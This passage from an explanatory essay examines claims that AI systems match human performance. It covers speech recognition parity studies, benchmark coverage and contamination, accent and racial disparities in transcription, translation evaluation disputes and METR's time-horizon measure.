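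The weights depend on what the transcript is for. "Uh-huh" doesn't matter in the minutes of a meeting, but it could be one of the most important words for a voice assistant that has to work out whether a caller has finished speaking. Mansfield and colleagues point out that listeners use such words without consciously noticing them, and suggest that a machine might need to transcribe better than people do to converse as well as they do. The people who will bear the consequences of the errors should set the weights before the test, and the developer should also publish the unweighted error counts so that a buyer with other priorities can apply different weights.

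### Right once or right every time

An average error rate also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same questions each time. Suppose two systems each answer 95% of questions correctly, but one always fails on the same 5% while the other fails at random. If a user asks the second system each question three times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right 99% of the time. Asking the first system again changes nothing, but its user can learn which questions not to give it. The two systems therefore need different kinds of supervision, even though their accuracy is the same.

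*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests this kind of reliability with 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four variants each. The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

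Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of the families completely right, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model that had a 97% chance on each answer, independently, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain families, just as transcription errors were concentrated in certain callers. Misjudged positions and miscounted objects, both mistakes of vision, made up more than half of the wrong answers from the 18 models. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind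 calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times, because the variants in a family are so similar. Resampling single questions would have treated four versions of one problem as four separate pieces of evidence.

Rojas adds that small error rates compound when a model works through many steps. A model that is right on 97% of steps will fail a 23-step task more often than it succeeds, if its errors are independent and it has no chance to correct them.

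The 85.8% doesn't measure how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a human reader. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that measure reliability for particular users. Humanity's First Exam is mainly the first kind, and a good one. Representative questions may uncover fewer new faults, but they are better evidence of how often a system will fail in use.

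The human figure that Faisal reports comes from a different measurement than the models' score, so the score doesn't show how models compare with people, even though Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that humans can easily solve. Four people answered each starting question once and averaged 90.8%. That is below the top models' score on single attempts, though the models also had to answer the variants. The way questions were selected favoured the people, because a question stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four had answered it correctly. If the 90.8% refers to those questions, then more than a third of them still had one wrong answer out of four.

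Nobody can tell from this how people would do on the 16-answer measure. If their errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get a whole family right only 21% of the time. Their errors would surely cluster too, so the real figure is probably much higher, but it could easily be below the models' 85.8%. In a fair comparison, testers would ask the same people all four variants on several days, mixed in with other questions, and give them credit only for a perfect set. People would remember some of their earlier answers, unlike a model that starts afresh each time, so the testers would need new variants for each session and would have to give the models the same ones.

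## How much of a task a test covers

The fourth premise of a parity claim is that the test covers the task. Microsoft tested its 2016 speech recogniser on telephone calls by 80 people. Even from a perfectly fair comparison with humans on those calls, a hospital could learn little about whether the system could transcribe a ward round.

Coverage is the share and variety of a task's real cases that a test contains. Suppose a test represents 70% of the cases in some task, and a machine succeeds on 95% of them. Nobody has tested the other 30%, so its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it always fails on those, to 96.5%, if it never does. In general, if *c* is the coverage and *s* the success rate on the tested part, the overall success rate *S* lies in the range

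$$cs \le S \le cs + (1 - c)$$

Adding more cases of the same kinds makes *s* more precise but leaves the range as wide as before.

Coverage is one part of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. A test can lack it because the test leaves out important parts of the ability, or because the score also reflects something else, such as whether a model can put its answer in a particular format. One of the paper's examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger ones.

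A narrow test is different from a distribution shift, in which the cases change after the test. If a developer claims that a speech recogniser can transcribe conversation but never tested it on meetings, the test was too narrow, because meetings were already part of the task. If a call centre's customers later switch to a new kind of headset, that is a distribution shift. The developer could have included meetings in the test, but not headsets that didn't exist yet.

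### What the telephone calls left out

Switchboard and CallHome contain only English telephone calls. They include no meetings recorded with a distant microphone and no hour-long recordings, and 80 speakers can represent only a few of the world's accents. Microsoft's system and transcribers also worked from audio already cut into utterances, whereas in ordinary work somebody has to find where each utterance begins.

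These gaps matter more because difficult speech doesn't always affect people and machines equally. After their transcripts were checked, IBM's three transcribers had error rates 33% to 46% higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the error rate of IBM's system was 87% higher. Saon and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which included about 1,960 hours of Switchboard-type calls and only 15 hours from CallHome. (The error rate of Microsoft's vendor also nearly doubled, so this advantage may be limited to careful transcribers.) A test on Switchboard alone would have hidden most of the gap between IBM's system and its best transcriber.

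### Familiar voices

Saon and colleagues at IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 callers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They warned that their models were "very good at memorizing speech patterns". If so, the test mostly covered voices the system had already learned, whereas a commercial service mostly handles new ones.

Stolcke and Droppo answered that the human transcribers also did worse on the four unfamiliar callers, by about as much as the machine. Comparing the machine with humans was a sensible way to separate familiarity from difficulty, but with so few callers, familiarity could still have lowered the machine's error rate by up to 2.7 points, about half of the 5.2-point gap between its error rates on Switchboard and CallHome. A test with 56 familiar callers and 56 new ones would have reduced the margin of error to about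 one point. IBM's researchers were evidently not convinced, since they raised the overlap again in 2021.

### Learning the test

A public test can also become less informative over the years, even if its contents stay the same. One cause is contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers get into a system's training data. Another is tuning to the test, which occurs when a developer uses the scores to choose between versions of a system. Tuning is less obvious because the developer never trains on the items. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a recogniser, all with a true error rate of 6%, and their measured error rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best version's measured error rate will be about 5.7% on average, although it is no better than the others.

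Microsoft avoided tuning its system directly to the test by using separate development data to weight the system's parts. But a whole field can tune to a test without any one team doing so, if researchers keep copying whatever lowered the error rate before. IBM's results on older, long-unused calls suggest that most of the progress on Switchboard was real.

Recent speech models provide stronger evidence of the problem. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 openly available recognisers on passages where the sound alone would not lead a listener to the official transcript. They took many of these passages from VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings with poor official transcripts, which systematically omit, for example, the "thank you, Mr President" that speakers begin with. A panel of four models marked about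 3% of the words in the transcripts as wrong, and 93% of the panel's corrections also appeared in a human-corrected version.

The six recognisers with the lowest error rates, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes. Recognisers with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The mistakes affect 3% of the words, so copying 30% of them lowers a measured error rate by about 0.9 points, and copying 10% lowers it by 0.3. Copying could therefore account for much of the top six recognisers' advantage.

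Lebryk and colleagues also silenced spoken numbers in the recordings. On the LibriSpeech audiobooks, the top models still produced the exact missing number about 40% of the time. When two spellings sound the same, such as "anyone" and "any one", eight of the 11 models also tended to use the one in the answer key.

Many of the models copied far fewer of the mistakes when a synthetic voice unrelated to the test read the same words, so they had not simply become worse at recognizing speech. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a real test clip had a similar effect on five of them. The sound of the test recordings seems to have triggered a way of transcribing that suited the answer key but had no use outside the test.

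Nobody knows how the models came to copy mistakes, partly because developers publish so little about their training data. Speaker overlap does not seem to explain it. In a widely used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the affected models reproduced 22% of the mistakes for these speakers and 26% for the others. This result is only about copied mistakes, so it does not show whether familiar voices made Switchboard easier.

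### Translating sentences and translating articles

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed parity in another field, the translation of Chinese news into English. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one sentence at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately a translation conveyed its meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, which met the paper's definition of parity. Hassan and colleagues collected more than 1,800 ratings for each system, but said that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

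Even as a test of Chinese news, though, it had two gaps. The workers judged isolated sentences in random order, while a translator works on a whole article. Also, only half of the 2,001 test sentences were originally Chinese. The rest came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for a competition, so the machine was translating them back into English. Translated text is usually simpler than original text, which should make it easier for a machine to translate.

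In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank Microsoft's human and machine translations alongside Google's. They saw the sentences in order, with the neighbouring ones visible. In scores calculated from the rankings, the human translations of articles originally written in Chinese got 1.94 and Microsoft's system got 1.20, a significant difference. On articles originally written in English, the system scored slightly higher than the human translations, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

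They also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. The human translations led by about five points out of 100 on the sentences originally written in Chinese but had no lead on the others, so the choice of source texts had helped produce the tie. The evidence for the five-point lead was borderline (*p* = 0.06, or below 0.05 in an analysis of the Chinese sentences alone), but it came from Microsoft's own raters and procedure.

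The professionals saw a larger difference between human and machine than the researchers did, and agreed with each other more often. There were only two professionals, so this is weak evidence about expert judgment in general.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context. They used only news articles originally written in Chinese and recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience. The translators chose between a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or a whole article. One group compared the translations with the Chinese original, and another judged only the quality of the English.

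| Question and unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When judging meaning, the translators had no significant preference between single sentences but significantly preferred the human versions of whole articles. That contrast alone doesn't prove that the two results differ, but excluding ties, the human version won 46% of the sentence comparisons and 58% of the article comparisons, a rise of 13 points with a margin of error of about 10 points. Professionals judged both, so the choice of raters can't explain the rise.

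Someone reading single sentences would miss inconsistencies between them. In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Within six sentences, the machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

The raters in this experiment often disagreed, and Läubli and colleagues had assumed from the start that professional translation was still better. However, the two groups of critics later worked together, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports that the professional translations also contained significantly fewer errors. The 2018 system translated each sentence separately. Current models can read the whole article, so these results don't show how well they translate, but a test of single sentences still wouldn't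 show whether they keep a name consistent throughout an article.

### How benchmarks choose their questions

Many language model benchmarks raise similar doubts about what they cover. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% used only readily available data, while 17% included some random sampling and 7% relied on it entirely. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

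More than half of the benchmarks at least partly used targeted sampling, in which researchers map out the task and choose items from different parts of it. This can work better than random sampling for rare but important cases. However, without random sampling, testers can't calculate a margin of error for the task as a whole. A score of 90% then describes only the chosen items, and readers have to judge how typical those are.

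### Questions that people find easy

A model can do very well on existing tests and still be far behind ordinary people on something those tests leave out. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images and videos that require viewers to infer something they can't directly see. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the 522 questions correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 55.4% in the ranking published by Scale Labs. Scale Labs also lists it at 99.2% on a test of long software engineering tasks.

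The examples in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) don't look difficult. One asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, and they would, in the gaps. Another shows horses ploughing a field and asks whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models got both questions wrong on all three attempts.

The selection of questions favoured people to some extent. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only those whose answers they unanimously agreed on. This removed the scenes that people find confusing, so the human score would probably be lower in everyday life. But Guo and colleagues do not report choosing questions because models failed them, and people led GPT-6 Astra by 34 to 43 points in each of the four categories (time, space, social situations and context). Unanimous review alone is unlikely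 to have produced such a large lead.

Some of the gap depended on how the researchers ran the models. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it could use tools to inspect the material over many steps. The best score with tools was 59.3%, still far below the human result. The answers about social situations need some caution, because people from other cultures might interpret a scene differently. Guo and colleagues treat the results on beliefs and intentions as agreement with their annotators rather than as the truth about the people in the pictures.

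The best models did far better on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues released a month later. Some of those models were newer, but the gap is probably due mainly to the different questions on the two tests. Either score alone would be a poor basis for a claim about "simple tasks". A high position on a broad index isn't enough either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index did not meet Epoch's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

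### Ways to show coverage

To show that a test covers a task, a developer should first define the set of cases the claim is about. A call centre, for instance, could list a year's calls and work out what share of the speech is of each kind. In this invented example, the machine makes fewer errors than people on quiet lines but more on everything else.

| Kind of call | Share of words | Machine's error rate | People's error rate |
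|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet line | 70% | 4% | 5% |
| Background noise | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Several speakers | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| All calls | 100% | 8.2% | 6.3% |

A test of only quiet calls would favour the machine, although people do better over the whole year. A random sample of all the calls would show people's advantage, but might contain too few calls with several speakers to measure performance on them well. The tester can instead draw an equal number of calls at random from each category and weight each category's result by its share of the year's calls, as in the last row.

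The population of tasks is harder to define when the claim is about work in general. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to tests that choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their 206 tasks come from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and trading, and leave out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the progress of expensive models, but a high score would not support a claim about typical office work.

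Testers also need held-out items, which developers have not seen or used. Lebryk and colleagues recommend keeping the main test private, or at least separating training and test recordings by date or speaker. For their own study, they collected parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after the models' training had ended. But outsiders can't check a private test's answer key, and even the public Switchboard key went uncorrected for two decades. As a compromise, Google DeepMind published about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, drawn from across the exam, and withheld the rest.

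Finally, the developer should report results by category, for both people and the machine. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by nine points overall on Humanity's Sixth Sense. But in one run of the 27 questions about which spaces a person or object could reach, GPT-6 Astra answered 6 correctly and Claude answered 16. With 27 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so readers also need to know the size of each category. They also need a list of the parts of the task that the test omits, similar to the list of unsolved problems in Microsoft's 2017 announcement.

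## What happens when conditions change

Even a test that covers a whole task shows only how a system performs under the conditions at the time. If a call centre tests a speech recogniser in March and takes on customers from another region in June, the March result may no longer hold. This kind of change, called a distribution shift, can make false the fifth premise of a parity claim, that the result holds in the conditions of use.

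A simple sum helps to separate the main kinds of shift. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of words that come from calls of kind *k*, and *e*<sub>k</sub> is the error rate on those calls, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

An unfamiliar accent or a new headset adds a kind of call whose error rate nobody has measured. A change in the mix of calls changes each category's share of the words but not its error rate. In the invented call centre, the machine got 8.2% of a year's words wrong, against 6.3% for people. If quiet lines fall from 70% of the words to 40%, while noisy calls and calls with several speakers rise to 30% each, the machine's error rate becomes 14.2% and the people's 8.0%, though neither has got worse at any kind of call. Testers who have results for each category can calculate these rates without a new test.

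What counts as a correct answer can also change. A client who wanted tidy transcripts may start to want every "um", so transcripts that used to be correct would now contain errors. Of the five recognisers that McGuire tested, all but OpenAI's Whisper have a setting for this.

### People get worse too

People also mishear more on a bad line, so a rise in a machine's error rate doesn't by itself refute a parity claim. The machine has to lose more than people do. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *h* the people's, and 1 and 2 stand for the old and new conditions, the relative loss is

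$$R = \frac{m_2 / m_1}{h_2 / h_1}$$

An *R* of 1 means that the change multiplied the machine's and the humans' errors by the same factor. The table gives *R* for the move from Switchboard to CallHome, pairing each company's machine with each company's human baseline.

| | IBM's best transcriber (errors × 1.33) | Microsoft's vendor (errors × 1.92) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's system (errors × 1.87) | 1.40 | 0.98 |
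| Microsoft's system (errors × 1.90) | 1.42 | 0.99 |

The two machines lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy on CallHome. Xiong and colleagues compared their machine with the vendor and concluded that the same informality and recording conditions make CallHome hard for both computers and people. Saon and colleagues, who used a careful expert for comparison, concluded that mismatched conditions hurt recognisers more than people. The conclusions differed because the companies used different human baselines, and would have been the same if the companies had swapped machines.

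Ratios can mislead when error rates are low. If a machine's error rate rises from 1% to 3% while people's rises from 6% to 10%, the machine's rate has tripled and people's has grown only 1.7 times. But the machine has added fewer errors and still makes less than a third as many as people do. A claim about the new conditions needs both the machine's score and people's score in those conditions. *R* mainly helps a buyer judge how far to trust an old result before anyone has run a new test.

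### Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The test used 2,141 snippets from each group, averaging about 17 seconds and matched by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for Black speakers, including the most accurate, Microsoft's, which had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

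For anyone who needs a usable transcript, the difference is larger than the averages show. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The systems probably made more errors on Black speakers' audio because of pronunciation and rhythm rather than unfamiliar words. Their vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words that each group used. Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word, and the systems made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers' versions. The researchers thought the likely reason was too little training audio from Black speakers.

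Some of the gap may have come from recording quality. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) reports that Whisper got 56% of the words wrong in interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, which the interviewers had recorded on tape, and 29% wrong in 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. But poor recordings can't explain all of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found. More than half of their Black speakers came from Washington, DC, where the recordings were digital, and the median error rate there was still 31%, against 15% and 18% at the two sites with white speakers.

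The study gives no human error rate because it used human transcripts as the answer key. It therefore shows that the machines did worse on Black speakers, but not that their accuracy fell more than people's would have. People may also have found these recordings harder, since the transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the snippets in the Black speakers' collection and 11% in the white speakers'.

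Court reporters provide stronger evidence that people lose accuracy. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) point out that court reporters' certificates require 95% or 98% accuracy but do not test nonstandard dialects. In a blog post with the same title, Jones and Kalbfeld describe how 27 reporters from the Philadelphia courts transcribed clear recordings of African American English, hearing each sentence twice. The reporters got 82.9% of the words right. In 31% of the sentences, their mistakes changed the who, what, when or where.

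The human error rate of 17% is more than three times what a 95% accuracy certificate allows, while the commercial recognisers' errors not quite doubled. We can't conclude from this that people lose more accuracy than machines, because the researchers chose sentences with features of the dialect that might cause trouble, and certification mainly uses the speech of lawyers and judges. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give people and machines the same recordings of both groups of speakers.

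### Accents and five years of new systems

For non-native speakers, the difference between accents can be greater than the difference between products. McGuire had five recognisers transcribe simple English sentences that people from six language backgrounds had read aloud. Whisper got 0.7% of words wrong for Americans, 2.1% for Hindi speakers and 12.4% for Vietnamese speakers. (The measure is similar to word error rate but cannot exceed 100%.) McGuire described the best systems' averages, of about 5%, as "approaching human-level accuracy", but took the human figures from studies of other recordings. Nobody measured how well people transcribe these speakers. Each group also had only four speakers. If they varied as much as the callers on Switchboard, comparing people with a machine on four speakers would have a margin of error of more than four percentage points.

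Spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, cites average error rates of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers on cloud services. He adds, in Microsoft's defence, that its speech group acknowledged in talks that parity on one benchmark does not mean parity everywhere. Native speakers can be at a disadvantage too. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites tests in which Whisper was more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones.

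Bigger models have not consistently closed these gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, it tracked the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points, depending on the set, and shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. In one of those two, recordings from the British Isles, the gap returned to its historical average with the newest system.

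Picking the worst accent after seeing the results makes the gaps look larger, and several of the systems were built with other aims, such as covering more languages. But the developers had little chance of noticing the problem, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took any account of accents.

Targeted training can reduce disparities in speech recognition. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to select extra training speech, which cut one recogniser's disparity by 39%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) also reduced a gap between Black and white tutors by training on Black speech, but could not eliminate it. The remaining errors affected how software rated the tutors' teaching. The software rated Black tutors' teaching talk higher than white tutors' when it worked from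 human transcripts, but not when it worked from automatic ones.

### Varied training and invented text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its Whisper model, argues that people and machines usually take the same test after very different preparation. A machine that transcribes an audiobook from LibriSpeech has often trained on a thousand hours of LibriSpeech first, while a person has not. The test therefore measures how well the person handles new material but how well the machine handles familiar material.

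To make the comparison fairer, they tested Whisper on datasets without giving it any of their training recordings. On clean LibriSpeech audio, Whisper and an older model that had trained on LibriSpeech both had an error rate of 2.7%. Elsewhere they were far apart:

| Recordings | LibriSpeech-trained model | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% |
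| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |

Across all the other datasets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. Models trained on LibriSpeech could match a person there but made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings, where the best Whisper models roughly matched that person. The human baseline in this comparison was a single person. In a separate comparison on 25 varied recordings, four professional transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper.

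OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules for cleaning up transcripts before scoring. They based the rules on harmless differences that had counted as errors against Whisper, and warned that this could favour their own model. On several datasets the rules cut error rates by up to half, so part of Whisper's advantage may come from the scoring.

The last two rows of the table bear on the old dispute. Neither model was trained on telephone calls from either half of the test, and their error rates on CallHome were only 1.2 and 1.3 times their rates on Switchboard. These ratios are close to the 1.33 of IBM's best transcriber, which fits IBM's explanation that the specialised machines did so much worse on CallHome because nearly all their training calls resembled Switchboard. The evidence is suggestive at best, because both models had much higher error rates on Switchboard to begin with, which left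 less room for the rates to multiply.

Varied training did not make Whisper reliable everywhere. *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and patients at home, found a median error rate of 84% for Whisper. Amazon's general system, the most accurate of the four in the study, had an average error rate of 59%.

Whisper also sometimes transcribes words that nobody said. The part that produces text works like a language model, predicting likely next words with the audio as a guide, and it can keep producing plausible sentences when the audio gives little guidance. Li and colleagues found utterances with error rates above 100%, typically because Whisper had added many words, and excluded them from their analysis of meaning. McGuire found that a prompt meant to make Whisper keep hesitations often made it insert expressions that were not in the audio.

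Human transcribers normally mark a passage they can't make out, so a reader knows to check the recording. The reader gets no such warning when an AI system invents a fluent sentence. A single invention also barely changes the word error rate. If Whisper added a ten-word sentence to an hour of conversation containing 10,000 words, the rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points. Testers should therefore count invented passages separately and include silence, noise and mumbling in the test.

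### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Image researchers have come closer to the ideal experiment, in which people and machines take both an old test and a new one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set. They tried to repeat the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and having online workers check the labels. Models trained on ImageNet were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) reports that people did about equally well on both sets.

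On these figures the machines clearly lost more, even though the researchers had tried not to change anything. Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were harder because of small differences in how workers selected them. For example, the number of workers who must agree on a label before a picture is included can affect how typical the pictures are.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the answer key. More of the new pictures show several things, but the key accepts only one label for each. A model that answers "lamp" for a desk with a lamp and a keyboard may be marked wrong despite being correct. To measure how much more accuracy the models lost than people did, researchers have to score both with a key that accepts every correct label. The models tested are also old, and most were trained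 on far less varied pictures than today's models.

### Parity on average or in every group

Suppose 90% of a firm's callers have an accent the machine handles well and 10% have one it doesn't. The machine gets 4% of words wrong for the majority and 10% for the minority, while people get 5% and 7% wrong. Overall, the error rate is 4.6% for the machine and 5.2% for people. If the firm replaces people with the machine, it can truthfully say that the machine makes fewer errors, but one caller in ten will get worse service than before.

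The argument for judging by the average is that a firm that rejected this machine would have more errors in total. That is a good argument when the same customers share the gains and the losses, as when a machine is better on some of a customer's calls and worse on others, but it is much weaker when the losses always fall on the same customers. The average also depends on who is calling. If callers with the unfamiliar accent grew from 10% to more than 25% of the total, the machine would do worse than people overall too. A machine that does at least as well as people for every group of callers will do at least as well overall however the mix changes, because the mix only affects how much each group counts toward the average.

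A system can reach parity with humans in every group and still serve some groups badly. A machine that equalled the Philadelphia court reporters on African American English would get about one word in six wrong, so a court should want a minimum accuracy as well as parity.

Requiring parity in every group is expensive. For a non-inferiority test, the number of speakers needed in a group is roughly

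$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\, s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *s*<sub>d</sub> is how much the difference between machine and people varies from speaker to speaker, and *δ* is the margin. The value of *z*<sub>α</sub>, 1.96 for a 95% interval, guards against passing a machine that is too weak, while *z*<sub>β</sub> sets the chance that a machine truly equal to people will pass.

With the variation seen on Switchboard (2.65 points) and a margin of one point, a test of the average needs about 74 speakers to give a machine that performs as well as people a 90% chance of passing. If the same machine must pass in each of eight groups, it needs about a 98.7% chance in each to keep a 90% chance overall. That takes 123 speakers per group, or 984 in total, about 13 times as many. If results within a group vary twice as much, as they may for unfamiliar accents, that group needs four times as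 many speakers. Random sampling would be impractical for small groups, because finding 123 speakers from a group that makes up 2% of callers would require sampling about 6,150 people.

Nobody can test every group, since accents combine with age, gender and other traits. In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, the average error rate of 35% for Black speakers combined 41% for men and 30% for women. The developer and the people affected should choose the groups before the test, giving priority to large groups and those that errors would seriously harm. A developer without the money to test a thousand speakers can make a narrower claim, such as "as accurate as our transcribers for native speakers of American English", and a firm can keep sending calls from other speakers to human transcribers.

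### Why a result needs an expiry date

A new model can be better on average but much worse for some users. Metzger and colleagues compared MMS, a 2023 Meta system built to recognise more than a thousand languages, with an earlier version of Whisper. On one set of recordings of English speakers with a Nkore accent, MMS's error rate was 65 points higher. In six of their eight datasets, such increases in error were significantly larger for the minority accent than for the standard one. These systems came from different developers, but a firm that changes supplier runs the same risk.

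Even a small update can damage a model's performance. Li and colleagues gave Whisper extra training on utterances from interviews in African American English, and its average error rate on held-out utterances from the same collection fell from 34% to 27%. On the Princeville documentary, where they had also expected an improvement, it rose from 29% to 82%. Repeating only the original test after the update would have missed this decline.

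Human baselines also go out of date. In OpenAI's comparison with professional transcribers, the most accurate of the five services was the one whose staff had computer assistance. As more professionals work that way, a baseline from people typing unaided represents fewer of the services a buyer could choose.

A parity result should state the model version, the test date and an expiry date. It should lapse sooner if the model, the users or the equipment change. A hospital that runs a fixed copy of a speech recogniser may be able to use a result for some time if its patients and microphones stay much the same. If the supplier can replace the model at any time, the result may be out of date within days.

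## Human comparisons in tests of the most capable models

Microsoft's 2016 system only transcribed speech. General-purpose models now write software, prepare accounts and edit video. For most of these models, a developer can find one test on which the model beats people and another on which it does much worse than they do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, but it matched a paid freelancer on only about a fifth of real freelance projects. Both results can be right because the tests use people in different ways.

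### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds a given share of the time, usually 50%. It is not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

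METR begins by timing people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. In the original experiments, they earned bonuses for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

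METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts. Suppose four engineers try to repair a program. Three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up after three hours. METR would leave out the fourth attempt and take the geometric mean of the other three times, (40 × 60 × 90)<sup>1/3</sup>, which makes this a 60-minute task.

The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

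$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model gets these results:

| Time people take | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% |

The curve passes through all four points if *h* is 4 hours and *β* is about 0.79. This gives a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and an 80% time horizon of only 42 minutes. Real results are scattered, so METR picks the curve that makes them most probable.

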